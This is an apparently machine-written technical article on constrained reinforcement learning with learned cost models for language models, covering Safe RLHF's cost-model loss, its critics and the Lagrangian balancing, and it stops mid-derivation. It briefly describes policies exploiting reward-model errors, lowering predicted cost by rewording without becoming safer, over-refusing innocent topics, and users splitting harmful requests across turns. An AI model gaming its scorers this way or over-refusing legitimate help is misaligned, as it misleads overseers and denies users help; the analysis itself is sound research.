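# Constrained reinforcement learning with learned cost models for language models

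## Background: reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm, the cost, under a preset limit. The mathematics was developed in engineering, for problems such as maximizing a network's throughput while limiting delay. AI safety researchers adopted it in the late 2010s for robots and other agents that learn by trial and error, and since 2023 it has also been used to train large language models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, set the pattern for that use. It rewards the language model for helpful replies and limits the cost of harmful ones, with both scores coming from other models trained on human judgements.

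### Policies, rewards and human comparisons

In reinforcement learning an agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and lands in a new state. Over many rounds the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it acts by: for every state, a probability for each available action. The textbook form of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

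$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$.

For a language model, the state is the prompt $x$ and the action is the reply $y$, so the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. Nobody can write down a reward formula that tells a good answer to a medical question from a bad one, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good replies that people wrote. This teaches it to follow instructions, but good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities like politeness or safety seldom come down to one correct reply. Comparing two replies is much easier than writing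 an ideal one, so annotators look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better. In one example from the survey, a user asks who the South African president is, and the annotator prefers a reply that names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that political positions can change over one that says "Jacob Zuma".

A reward model turns such choices into scores. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, by removing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and putting in one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices. If $y_w$ is the reply that won and $y_l$ the one that lost, then

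$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Annotators split evenly between two replies with equal scores. A reply that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and a reply that scores three points higher wins about 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

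The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. This doesn't matter when the aim is simply more reward, but a limit such as "keep harm below zero" is meaningless if zero can be anywhere on the scale. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators also label each reply as safe or unsafe, which ties the zero of their cost model to the boundary between the two.

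The policy then trains against the reward model, and here a second difficulty comes in. The reward model is an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint may end up exploiting its mistakes instead of giving better replies. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

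The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's current replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours replies that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\tau$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Suppose the policy learns to always answer a prompt with one reply that the reference model would give one time in a thousand. The divergence on that prompt is then $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. With $\tau = 0.1$, the change improves the objective only if the reply scores more than about 0.7 points above the reference model's average.

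This penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting model, however harmful that model is, so a limit on harm has to come from something else. Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful on an evaluation set made up largely of prompts about harmful subjects. A policy that stayed perfectly close to Alpaca-7B would have kept giving harmful replies to about half of those prompts.

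### The constrained Markov decision process

Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the reference that later work on the subject cites for its basic definition. The book comes from the control of queues and networks. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, who minimizes one cost while inequality constraints hold the others in check. In the notation of reinforcement learning, a constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with some cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ added, each with its own limit $b_1, \dots, b_k$. The task is

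$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, k,$$

where $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $c_i$, added up over time just as $J_r$ adds up reward. The limits are numbers that people choose. They divide the policies into those that qualify and those that do not, and no amount of reward lets a policy over the limit back in.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses a problem with two states to show how a cost limit affects the best policy. In the left state, the agent can stay or move right. In the right state, it can only stay. Moving right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Staying on the right also has a reward of 1, but its cost is −1, which counts as a credit. Staying on the left has zero reward and zero cost. (Szepesvári writes the cost as a second reward that must not fall below a threshold, which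 is equivalent after a change of sign.) In the simplified version used here, only the first step counts, the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, and the expected cost must be at most zero.

| What the agent does on the left | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always moves right | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |
| Always stays | 0.25 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Moves right one time in three | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes |

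Without the limit, the agent should always move right. The limit forbids this, and the best remaining policy tosses a weighted coin, earning twice as much reward as the best permitted policy that never randomizes. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomize. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if any policy meets all $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that does not randomize. This example has one constraint, and the agent needs one extra action on the left. Szepesvári remarks that randomization can be hard to get people to accept in practice, because a website that shows customers different things at random has to justify doing so. This objection is weaker for language models, which usually sample their replies at random anyway.

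Two further features of the example also apply to chatbots. First, the agent meets its limit exactly, but it still incurs the full cost each time it moves right from the left, which the credit from starts on the right offsets. Second, the best policy depends on where the agent starts, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process the same policy can be best from every starting point. The agent could never move if it always began on the left, but it could always move if it began there half the time or less. For a language model the starting point is the prompt, so whether a policy keeps to an average limit depends on the mix of prompts it receives. A change in who uses the model can make the policy exceed a limit it met in training.

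### Safe exploration

The idea entered AI safety through the problem of safe exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described as one of several practical research problems. To learn, an agent has to try unfamiliar actions without knowing what they will do. In an Atari game, a bad action loses some points, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Common exploration methods choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, so they make no attempt to avoid danger, even where a little prior knowledge would be enough. The paper gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers, who needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

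Engineers could often avoid the problem by hand-coding a safeguard, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it came too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid, where nobody can list every possible failure in advance. They discussed several approaches, including simulation, expert demonstrations and human oversight. They mentioned constraints in one sentence, noting that some earlier work had used separate functions for safety and performance and tried to keep the safety function within bounds with high probability.

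Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. They argued that engineers already make systems safe by identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them, which is a constraint. A designer who instead folds safety into a single reward has to guess how heavily to penalize danger and cannot check the guess before training. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty may produce an agent that learns nothing.

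OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to make the proposal testable. Simulated robots (a point, a small car and a four-legged machine) have to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box among danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. The simulator returns a reward for the task and, separately, a cost of 1 at each step in which the robot does something unsafe. Eighteen of the environments include such dangers, and their layout changes at the start of every episode so that a robot cannot memorize a safe route.

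Ray and colleagues also answered an objection that applies to language models. If the person who writes the cost function gets it wrong, the agent will be unsafe in a new way, so constraints might only move the problem of specifying what people want. They replied that the methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well. They conjectured, without an experiment to support it, that a learned cost would carry over between tasks better than a learned reward. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling anything else, whereas "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Four years later, Safe RLHF learned a cost from human data, though for text and not for robots. The objection remains, because a learned cost can also be wrong.

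### Violations while learning, violations afterwards

A constraint can limit the harm an agent does while it learns, or the harm its final policy does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, called for agents to respect safety constraints both during the initial learning period and in normal operation. A method can produce a final policy that does little harm but fail to limit harm while the agent learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly during training, which no owner would accept, however well it moves in the end.

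Ray and colleagues therefore measured safety separately for the finished policy and for the training period. For the finished policy, they compared the average cost per episode with the limit. For the training period, they proposed the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Their baseline was PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in a form that ignored cost. Averaged over the eighteen environments, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost ended up exceeding the limit by only 2.6% as much as plain PPO did, but its cost rate was 24.5% of plain PPO's. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit, but this explains only part of the gap between the two figures. The version with the penalty also received only 24% of plain PPO's reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and others had designed to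 enforce limits at every update during training, kept 78% of the reward but did worse on both measures of safety, with 59% of plain PPO's excess cost and 65% of its cost rate.

Researchers still mostly judge the finished policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks compare algorithms on the reward and cost of the final policy, and treats the average cost over training as a separate metric. Some newer work checks safety both during training and in the final policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces PLS, which was the only method compared that met the cost limit in every task, and its experiments also found PLS safe during exploration. Staying safe is still harder during learning than afterward. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every interaction with a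 system whose dynamics are uncertain is a kind of exploration and may end in catastrophe.

Safe RLHF aims for a model that meets the cost limit after training, rather than one that stays within it throughout training. Dai and colleagues evaluated the trained models, and the share of replies on their evaluation set that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after three rounds. This aim is sensible for a chatbot, because harmful replies produced during training go only to the scoring models and to the crowdworkers who label samples of them, though the labelling is a real burden on those workers. A robot that breaks a vase during training does real damage, and mistakes made in training by a language model that learned by acting on live systems would also have consequences outside the laboratory.

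### A learned cost and a single step

Moving from robots to language models changed where the cost comes from. Safety Gym's simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can register a collision without error. No program can detect without error that a reply helps someone commit a crime. In Safe RLHF, the cost is the output of a cost model, $C(y,x)$, trained on human judgements of which replies are harmful, with scores above zero meaning harmful. The limit therefore applies to predicted harm. Whether actual harm also stays down depends on how accurate the predictions are, particularly for the replies that the policy learns to give.

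The second change is to the shape of the problem. A Safety Gym robot moves through many states and its costs add up along the way. Most RLHF treats the prompt as the only state and the whole reply as one action, after which the episode is over. Statisticians call this one-step problem a contextual bandit. The model still writes the reply piece by piece, but the reward model and the cost model each score it once, when it is complete. The sums over time disappear, and with them the discount factor and the probabilities of moving to a next state. What remains of the constrained Markov decision process is

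$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's adjustable parameters, $R$ is the reward model, and $d$ is a number that the developers choose, with larger values making the limit stricter. A weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, rises during training when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it meets it. Dai and colleagues had first written the requirement for every single reply, and replaced it with this average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stronger version.

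The one-step form is much simpler to train, but it cannot account for harm that builds up over several steps. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation of their work. In conversation, a user can spread a dangerous request over several turns, each of which gets a harmless answer. A language model that runs commands or sends email for someone can do damage through a long series of steps, even if a model that scores replies one at a time would rate each step as safe.

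It is unclear whether the cost limit in constrained training of language models still holds when training optimizes the policy hard against learned models that are sometimes wrong. It is also unclear whether the limit covers harm that a language model does through its actions as well as its words.

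## The learned cost model

Safe RLHF trains its cost model on human labels that mark each reply safe or unsafe and on human comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, combining both in one loss function. Later researchers have criticised this combination, some dropping the labels and others the comparisons.

### How people judged the replies

Dai and colleagues borrowed their annotation method from BeaverTails, a dataset that members of the same group had released earlier in 2023. A crowdworker first checks a question and its answer, as a pair, against 14 categories of harm. These include violence, financial crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse, but also lying and cheating, and discussion of divisive political subjects. The pair counts as safe only if it carries no risk in any category. The label therefore doesn't record how severe the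 harm is, and it depends on the researchers' choice of categories. A team that didn't consider political argument harmful would get a different cost model from the same replies.

The worker then sees two replies to one prompt and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, each time ignoring the other quality. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal consequences, and the other gives a complete, well-organized answer. The second reply ranks higher for helpfulness and the first for harmlessness.

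Crowdworkers at first found it hard to separate helpfulness from safety, so Dai and colleagues wrote two guides to explain the distinction. About 200 people applied for the work, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answer key. To test whether separate judgements were worthwhile, the researchers also had workers give a single overall preference on replies from the first round. Workers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the single preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

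The separation helped, but two people choosing between two replies at random would already agree half the time, so 66.53% is not high. Suppose each worker independently picks the truly more harmful reply with the same probability. Agreement of 66.53% then means that each worker is right about 79% of the time, and even a perfect cost model would match a given worker's choice only about 79% of the time. (The approval figures must measure something else, since two workers who each matched the researchers 90% of the time on a two-way choice would match each other at least 80% of the time.)

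The group later built a larger dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), with 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts. People and an AI model labelled the pairs jointly, which the group found more consistent than the purely human labelling of BeaverTails. The labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and can be put right without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs a government or professional response. Severe harm does lasting damage to whole groups of people.

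### The loss, term by term

Dai and colleagues built the cost model in the same way as a reward model, starting from the pretrained model LLaMA-7B. For each pair of replies, write $y_w$ for the reply that the worker ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ for the less harmful one. (The "winner" of a harm comparison is the worse reply.) Each reply also has a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if the worker labelled it harmful and $-1$ if the worker labelled it safe. Training minimizes

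$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big)\Big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)^2\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss from ordinary reward modelling. It shrinks as the more harmful reply's score rises above the other's. The second term uses the safe/unsafe labels and shrinks as the scores of harmful replies rise above zero and those of safe replies fall below it. The last term discourages very large scores. Dai and colleagues set its weight $\mu$ to zero in the first round of training and to 0.01 in the second and third.

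If the harmful reply in a pair scores 2.6 and the safe one −0.9, the comparison contributes $-\log\sigma(3.5)$, or 0.03, because the harmful reply correctly scores well above the safe one. The harmful reply's label contributes 0.07 and the safe reply's label 0.34, for a total of 0.44 before the last term. Most of the loss comes from the safe reply, whose score is correctly negative but not far below zero, so training would mainly push that score lower.

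The label term looks like an addition from a different kind of model, but Dai and colleagues show that it follows from the same Bradley-Terry formula. They imagine a reply $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, and give it a score of zero. The probability that a worker would rank a real reply $y$ as more harmful than $y_0$ is then

$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(y,x) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(y,x)\big).$$

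A "harmful" label is equivalent to a comparison that $y$ won against $y_0$, and a "safe" label to one that it lost. Nobody has to write the borderline reply, because the formula needs only its score. A reply with a score of 3 should look worse than the borderline reply about 95% of the time, and one with a score of −3 about 5% of the time. Dai and colleagues set the limit on average cost at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two, so they wanted a margin below the boundary in the later rounds.

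### How accurate the cost model is

Dai and colleagues tested each round's models on human judgements that they had held back from training.

| Training round | Reward model ranks a pair correctly | Cost model ranks a pair correctly | Cost model gets safe/unsafe right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 78.13% | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Second | 75.73% | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Third | 77.32% | 74.17% | 85.88% |
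| Single model for all rounds | 73.95% | 70.44% | 85.83% |

Disagreement among the workers limits ranking accuracy to roughly 79%. Accuracy is already 74 to 76%, so better modelling could add little unless the annotations also improved.

The safe/unsafe figure matters more for the limit, and it fell by about ten points after the first round. The rounds used different data, so the fall doesn't show that training made the cost model worse. From the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful replies from the latest language model, and workers labelled its replies, which were probably harder to judge. The cost model has to handle these cases because it scores a policy that has already learned to avoid the obvious harms, and it misjudged about one in seven of them. The accuracy figure does not separate harmful replies that pass as safe from safe replies that the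 cost model flags.

### What a score of zero means

Comparisons alone don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different number $b(x)$ to all the scores for each prompt $x$ doesn't change the loss. Consider two replies to a request for bomb-making instructions, one detailed and one sketchy, and two replies to a request for a bread recipe, one slightly careless about hygiene. If workers' choices imply a gap of 2 points in each pair, scores of 1 and −1 fit both pairs. So do 5 and 3 for the bomb and −3 and −5 for the bread. Under the first set of scores, the sketchy bomb instructions get −1 and count as "safe", while the careless bread recipe gets 1 and counts as "harmful".

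These offsets can't vary freely, because the network shares its parameters across prompts and will probably score most refusals alike. But a penalty on squared scores, like the one Dai and colleagues use, makes the problem worse if used without labels, because it centres the scores for each prompt around zero. The less harmful of two harmful replies would tend to score below zero.

The offsets depend only on the prompt, so they add the same amount to every policy's average cost and leave the best policy unchanged if the weight on cost is fixed. Safe RLHF instead uses a multiplier that rises when average cost is above a limit and falls when it is below. The offsets shift the point at which the multiplier changes direction, so Safe RLHF needs the labels to determine when to stop raising it.

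Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, present HC-RLHF, a method that adds a statistical guarantee that average cost stays under a limit. They trained its cost model on the BeaverTails comparisons with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They left out the label terms, which they describe as artificially inflating the cost of harmful replies and deflating the cost of harmless ones. They still treat any cost above zero as harmful, and on that basis count 97 to 99% of HC-RLHF's replies as safe. They also test limits of −4, −7, −9 and −12. Each is stricter than the last on the same model's scale, but no label connects any of them to what a person would call safe.

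How much this matters depends on how often the safer of two replies is still unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* marks the safer reply in each pair, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged that reply unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs. The same check found only 6.6% in HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, so an overly strict judge can't be the whole explanation. A cost model trained only on pairs like these would get little information about where its zero belongs, though the share of unsafe replies may differ in the sister dataset that HC-RLHF used.

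Other results for HC-RLHF don't depend on where the cost model puts its zero. GPT-4o-mini compared replies from a version of Llama 3.2 trained with each method, and judged HC-RLHF's reply less harmful on 46 of 100 test prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. This supports the claim that HC-RLHF is safer than Safe RLHF, at least with the label-free cost model that Chittepu and colleagues used for both, but it doesn't show that either is safe. The researchers could calibrate the threshold afterwards by labelling a sample of replies and finding the score that best separates safe from unsafe. That would correct an offset common to all prompts, but not offsets that vary between prompts.

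The labels set the zero point of the cost scale but don't determine how far above zero a harmful reply should score. Workers give an insult the same label as instructions to poison a water supply, and they never compare replies to different prompts, so the data contain no judgement that the instructions should score higher. A network may still learn to score them higher, for instance because workers agree more readily about them, but averaging the costs treats the scores as comparable amounts of harm. The severity levels of Ji and colleagues could supply the missing information. However, their classifier, trained on those levels, was right 93% of the time about whether a reply was harmful but identified only 64% of severe cases as severe.

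### Comparisons against labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, that Safe RLHF's cost model learns too much from comparisons and too little from labels. With $k$ replies to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons should increasingly outweigh the labels as $k$ grows. The model must also rank pairs of safe replies, which could push the cost of the worse one above zero, classifying it as unsafe.

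Their example has five replies, and thus ten comparisons and five labels. One reply is very safe, and they fix its score at $C_1 = -0.9$. Another is also safe, but workers consistently rank it as slightly more harmful. Its score $C_2$ feels an upward push from $N$ comparisons and a downward push from $K$ labels, and settles where the two balance:

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\big(1 + e^{\,C_2 - C_1}\big).$$

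At $C_2 = 0.1$ the right-hand side is $0.525 \times 3.72$, or about 1.95. With ten comparisons and five labels, the ratio is 2, so the reply's score is slightly above 0.1, on the harmful side, although every worker labelled it safe. With nine replies the ratio would be 4 and the score about 0.7.

The arithmetic is right, but the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down counts both replies' labels again in every pair. Five replies give ten comparisons and twenty label terms, and the ratio of comparisons to label terms is one to two for any number of replies. In the example, each comparison between the two safe replies therefore comes with one copy of the second reply's label, so $N/K = 1$ and the balance point is $C_2 = C_1/2 = -0.45$, which keeps the second reply on the safe side.

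More generally, no safe reply settles above zero if scores can move freely and the labels are consistent with the rankings. When a safe reply's score is at zero or above, its label pushes the score down with a strength of at least one half, while a comparison with a lower-scoring reply pushes it up with a strength of at most one half. Pandit and colleagues give a second example, a pair with almost the same scores as the 2.6 and −0.9 above, and report a loss of 12.2 rather than 0.44. They put the safe reply in the position that Dai and colleagues reserve for the more harmful one, so the formula penalizes the correct order.

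Real networks can't adjust each score independently, and workers' labels sometimes contradict their rankings, so comparisons could still cause some safe replies to be scored as unsafe. Measurements are needed to tell whether this happens.

### Keywords

Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from the project's own test data. The model caught all 534 harmful replies but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, far below the 85% or so that Dai and colleagues reported. Because both tests used data from the same project, a gap this wide suggests that the set-ups differed, perhaps in the version of the model or the cut-off each team used.

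They attribute the false alarms to keywords. In their main example, a novelist asks how a character in a jailbreak scene could realistically pick a basic lock. The reply says that nobody can do it without a lockpick and recommends calling a locksmith or waiting. A human expert judged this reply safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe. The model also gave 0.70 to a flat refusal to explain how to trick officials into handing over government data, and 0.60 to an account of how forensic laboratories detect poison. All three replies mention something dangerous without helping anyone do it.

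These examples fit the keyword explanation but don't establish it. A model that marks 91% of safe replies as unsafe will flag most safe replies whether or not they mention poison. A misplaced cut-off would produce the same examples. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the scores of harmless replies with and without alarming words, ideally in pairs that differ only in those words. Pandit and colleagues come closest to this with XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 that are dangerous. When the cost model scored Safe RLHF's own answers, it got 18 right in the first group and 14 in the second. Failure on both groups looks more like a general tendency to flag everything than sensitivity to particular words.

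Pandit and colleagues also suspect that the cost model can miss harmful replies that avoid the telltale words, but their figures give this less support. Among 1,000 of Safe RLHF's replies, its cost model marked only 94 as safe, and experts disagreed with 8 of those verdicts, or about 9%. Their replacement classifier marked 786 as safe, and experts disagreed with 72, also about 9%.

If the false alarms do arise as described, the policy would lower its predicted cost by rewording harmless replies, without becoming any safer. It would also learn to avoid subjects such as locks and poisons, even when the user's purpose is innocent.

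### A plain classifier instead

The replacement uses no comparisons. Pandit and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which its developers had already tuned for safe conversation, and retrained its last six layers with a new output that gives the probability of harm. They trained it on 2,500 prompt-reply pairs, each with one label, from a collection of about 3,680. A single expert wrote and labelled most of the collection, and the rest came from language models, Safe RLHF's data and prompts modelled on a public jailbreak benchmark. The collection deliberately includes harmless replies that contain alarming words.

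The classifier scored the lock-picking reply 0.05 in one table and 0.005 in another, both of which count as safe. When Pandit and colleagues trained it on Safe RLHF's data, it classified 970 of the 1,000 test examples correctly. When they used it as the cost model in Safe RLHF's otherwise unchanged training method, the share of the policy's replies that human evaluators judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3% on the team's own prompts, and from 57.0% to 71.0% on the outside benchmark JailbreakBench.

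The classifier still reflects choices about what counts as harm. Under its labelling rule, any information that could help someone do wrong counts as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Another novelist asks how citizens in a dystopia might smuggle information past surveillance, and the reply suggests coded messages, art, encrypted communication and the Tor browser. The expert labelled this reply unsafe and the classifier scored it 0.994, though many readers would call it ordinary help with a plot. A plain classifier fixes the zero firmly, but its labellers decide where the zero is, and here one expert did most of the labelling.

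Dai and colleagues had tried the same idea two years earlier and got the opposite result. They trained a policy with the raw output of a safety classifier as its cost, and it became harmless much less efficiently than with their combined cost model, as judged by GPT-4's comparisons with the starting model. Their explanation is that the policy learns which direction to move in from comparisons and when it has gone far enough from labels. A classifier is trained only to separate harmful replies from harmless ones, so nothing in its training makes it rank a partial refusal as safer than full instructions when both are harmful. A policy that gives full instructions needs that ranking to improve step by step.

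The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Dai and colleagues changed the cost signal within one training pipeline, while Pandit and colleagues changed the loss, the labelling rule, the training examples and the underlying model together. Their underlying model also had prior safety training that LLaMA-7B lacked. Any of these differences could explain their gain. Training the same network on the same replies with and without the comparison term, then training a policy with each resulting cost model, would settle most of the disagreement. The evidence so far favours keeping comparisons for direction and adding many more harmless replies on dangerous subjects to the labelled data.

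### Costs learned in other ways

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) derives a cost signal from the language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, instead of from a separate scoring model. Its method, SaP, learns several flat boundaries in the space of those activations. Text counts as safe if it lies on the safe side of every boundary and unsafe otherwise. SaP learns the boundaries, including a separate threshold for each, using only safe/unsafe labels. If the activations cross a boundary during a reply, SaP changes them slightly to move them back and lets the model continue.

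SaP acts while the model generates text and doesn't change its weights, so it replaces constrained training rather than providing a cost for it. Across nine kinds of attack, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama 2 and from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. On Ministral, however, it sometimes produced incoherent text under attack. The boundaries also specialized without any information about categories. On BeaverTails, one responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. This would help a developer see which kind of harm had triggered a limit, which a single cost score can't show.

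Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural-network classifier on the same activations and used it to steer replies in the same way. On Llama 2, the classifier told safe text from unsafe more accurately than SaP (97.28% against 91.24%) but gave a weaker defence. Dai and colleagues had found something similar in training. A model can classify replies accurately and still give poor guidance on how to make a harmful one safe.

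A language model can also judge replies against written rules. The judge in one of HC-RLHF's evaluations received a list of things to look for, including discrimination, illegality, insults, pornography and breaches of privacy, and scored each reply from 1 to 10. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used a judge to clean data, keeping only pairs in which the preferred reply was safe and the other was unsafe. That left 6,962 of the 43,452 pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*. This check can catch errors in human rankings. In one discarded pair, a user wanted to hide a licence plate to steal petrol, and the annotation preferred a reply that discussed putting the plate in the boot over one that only asked whether anything would help.

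Neither work used the judge's verdict as a training cost, but the filter could repair a cost model like HC-RLHF's. If every pair has one safe reply and one unsafe reply, a penalty that centres each pair's costs on zero puts the boundary between the two replies, roughly where the labels would have put it. However, the filter discards 84% of the pairs, and the definition of harm then comes from the judge's instructions and tendencies instead of from the crowdworkers.

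## How Safe RLHF balances reward against cost

Safe RLHF weighs harm against helpfulness with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which changes throughout training. The multiplier is needed because the cost model scores each reply but does not determine how much a point of harm should count against a point of helpfulness. Dai and colleagues took the idea from the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimization.

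### From a limit to a penalty

Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the policy's average reward and $J_C(\theta)$ its average cost plus $d$. Since the limit on average cost is $-d$, a positive $J_C$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. The constrained problem then becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the bracket always grows with $\lambda$, so the inner maximum is infinite and the policy cannot be the minimum. For a policy below the limit, $J_C$ is negative, so the best choice of $\lambda$ is zero and only $-J_R$ remains. The solution is therefore the most helpful policy among those that meet the limit.

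An infinite penalty cannot be computed, so training alternates between a small step that improves the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and a small step that adjusts $\lambda$ with the policy fixed. The penalty is therefore always finite, and a policy that is over the cost limit can still increase its objective by being more helpful.

### One step of training

Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced and uses a frozen copy of that model as the reference model.

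1. The policy writes two replies to each prompt in a batch.
2. Training assigns the reward and cost scores of each finished reply to its last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and gives every earlier token zero.
3. For every token, training computes $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, that token's contribution to the divergence from the reference model. It multiplies this by $\tau = 0.1$, subtracts the result from the reward and adds it to the cost.
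4. Two more networks, called critics, predict from each point in the reply how much reward and how much cost are still to come. Comparing the predictions with what followed gives each token a reward advantage $\hat{A}_r$ and a cost advantage $\hat{A}_c$, which measure how much better or worse things turned out than the critics expected.
5. Training combines the two advantages into one number, $(\hat{A}_r - \lambda \hat{A}_c)/(1+\lambda)$. PPO makes tokens with a high combined advantage more likely and tokens with a low one less likely. Its clipping rule is meant to remove the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 10% in one update.
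6. Training updates $\lambda$ from a moving average of recent costs.

Dai and colleagues also kept training the policy on the instruction data used for Alpaca-7B, reducing the weight on that data from 8 in the first round to 2 and then 1.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At $\lambda = 1$ each gets half the weight, and at $\lambda = 4$ cost gets 80%. Without the division, a large $\lambda$ would make each policy update very large.

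The division also explains why the divergence penalty appears on both sides. Write $K$ for the divergence. The combined objective is

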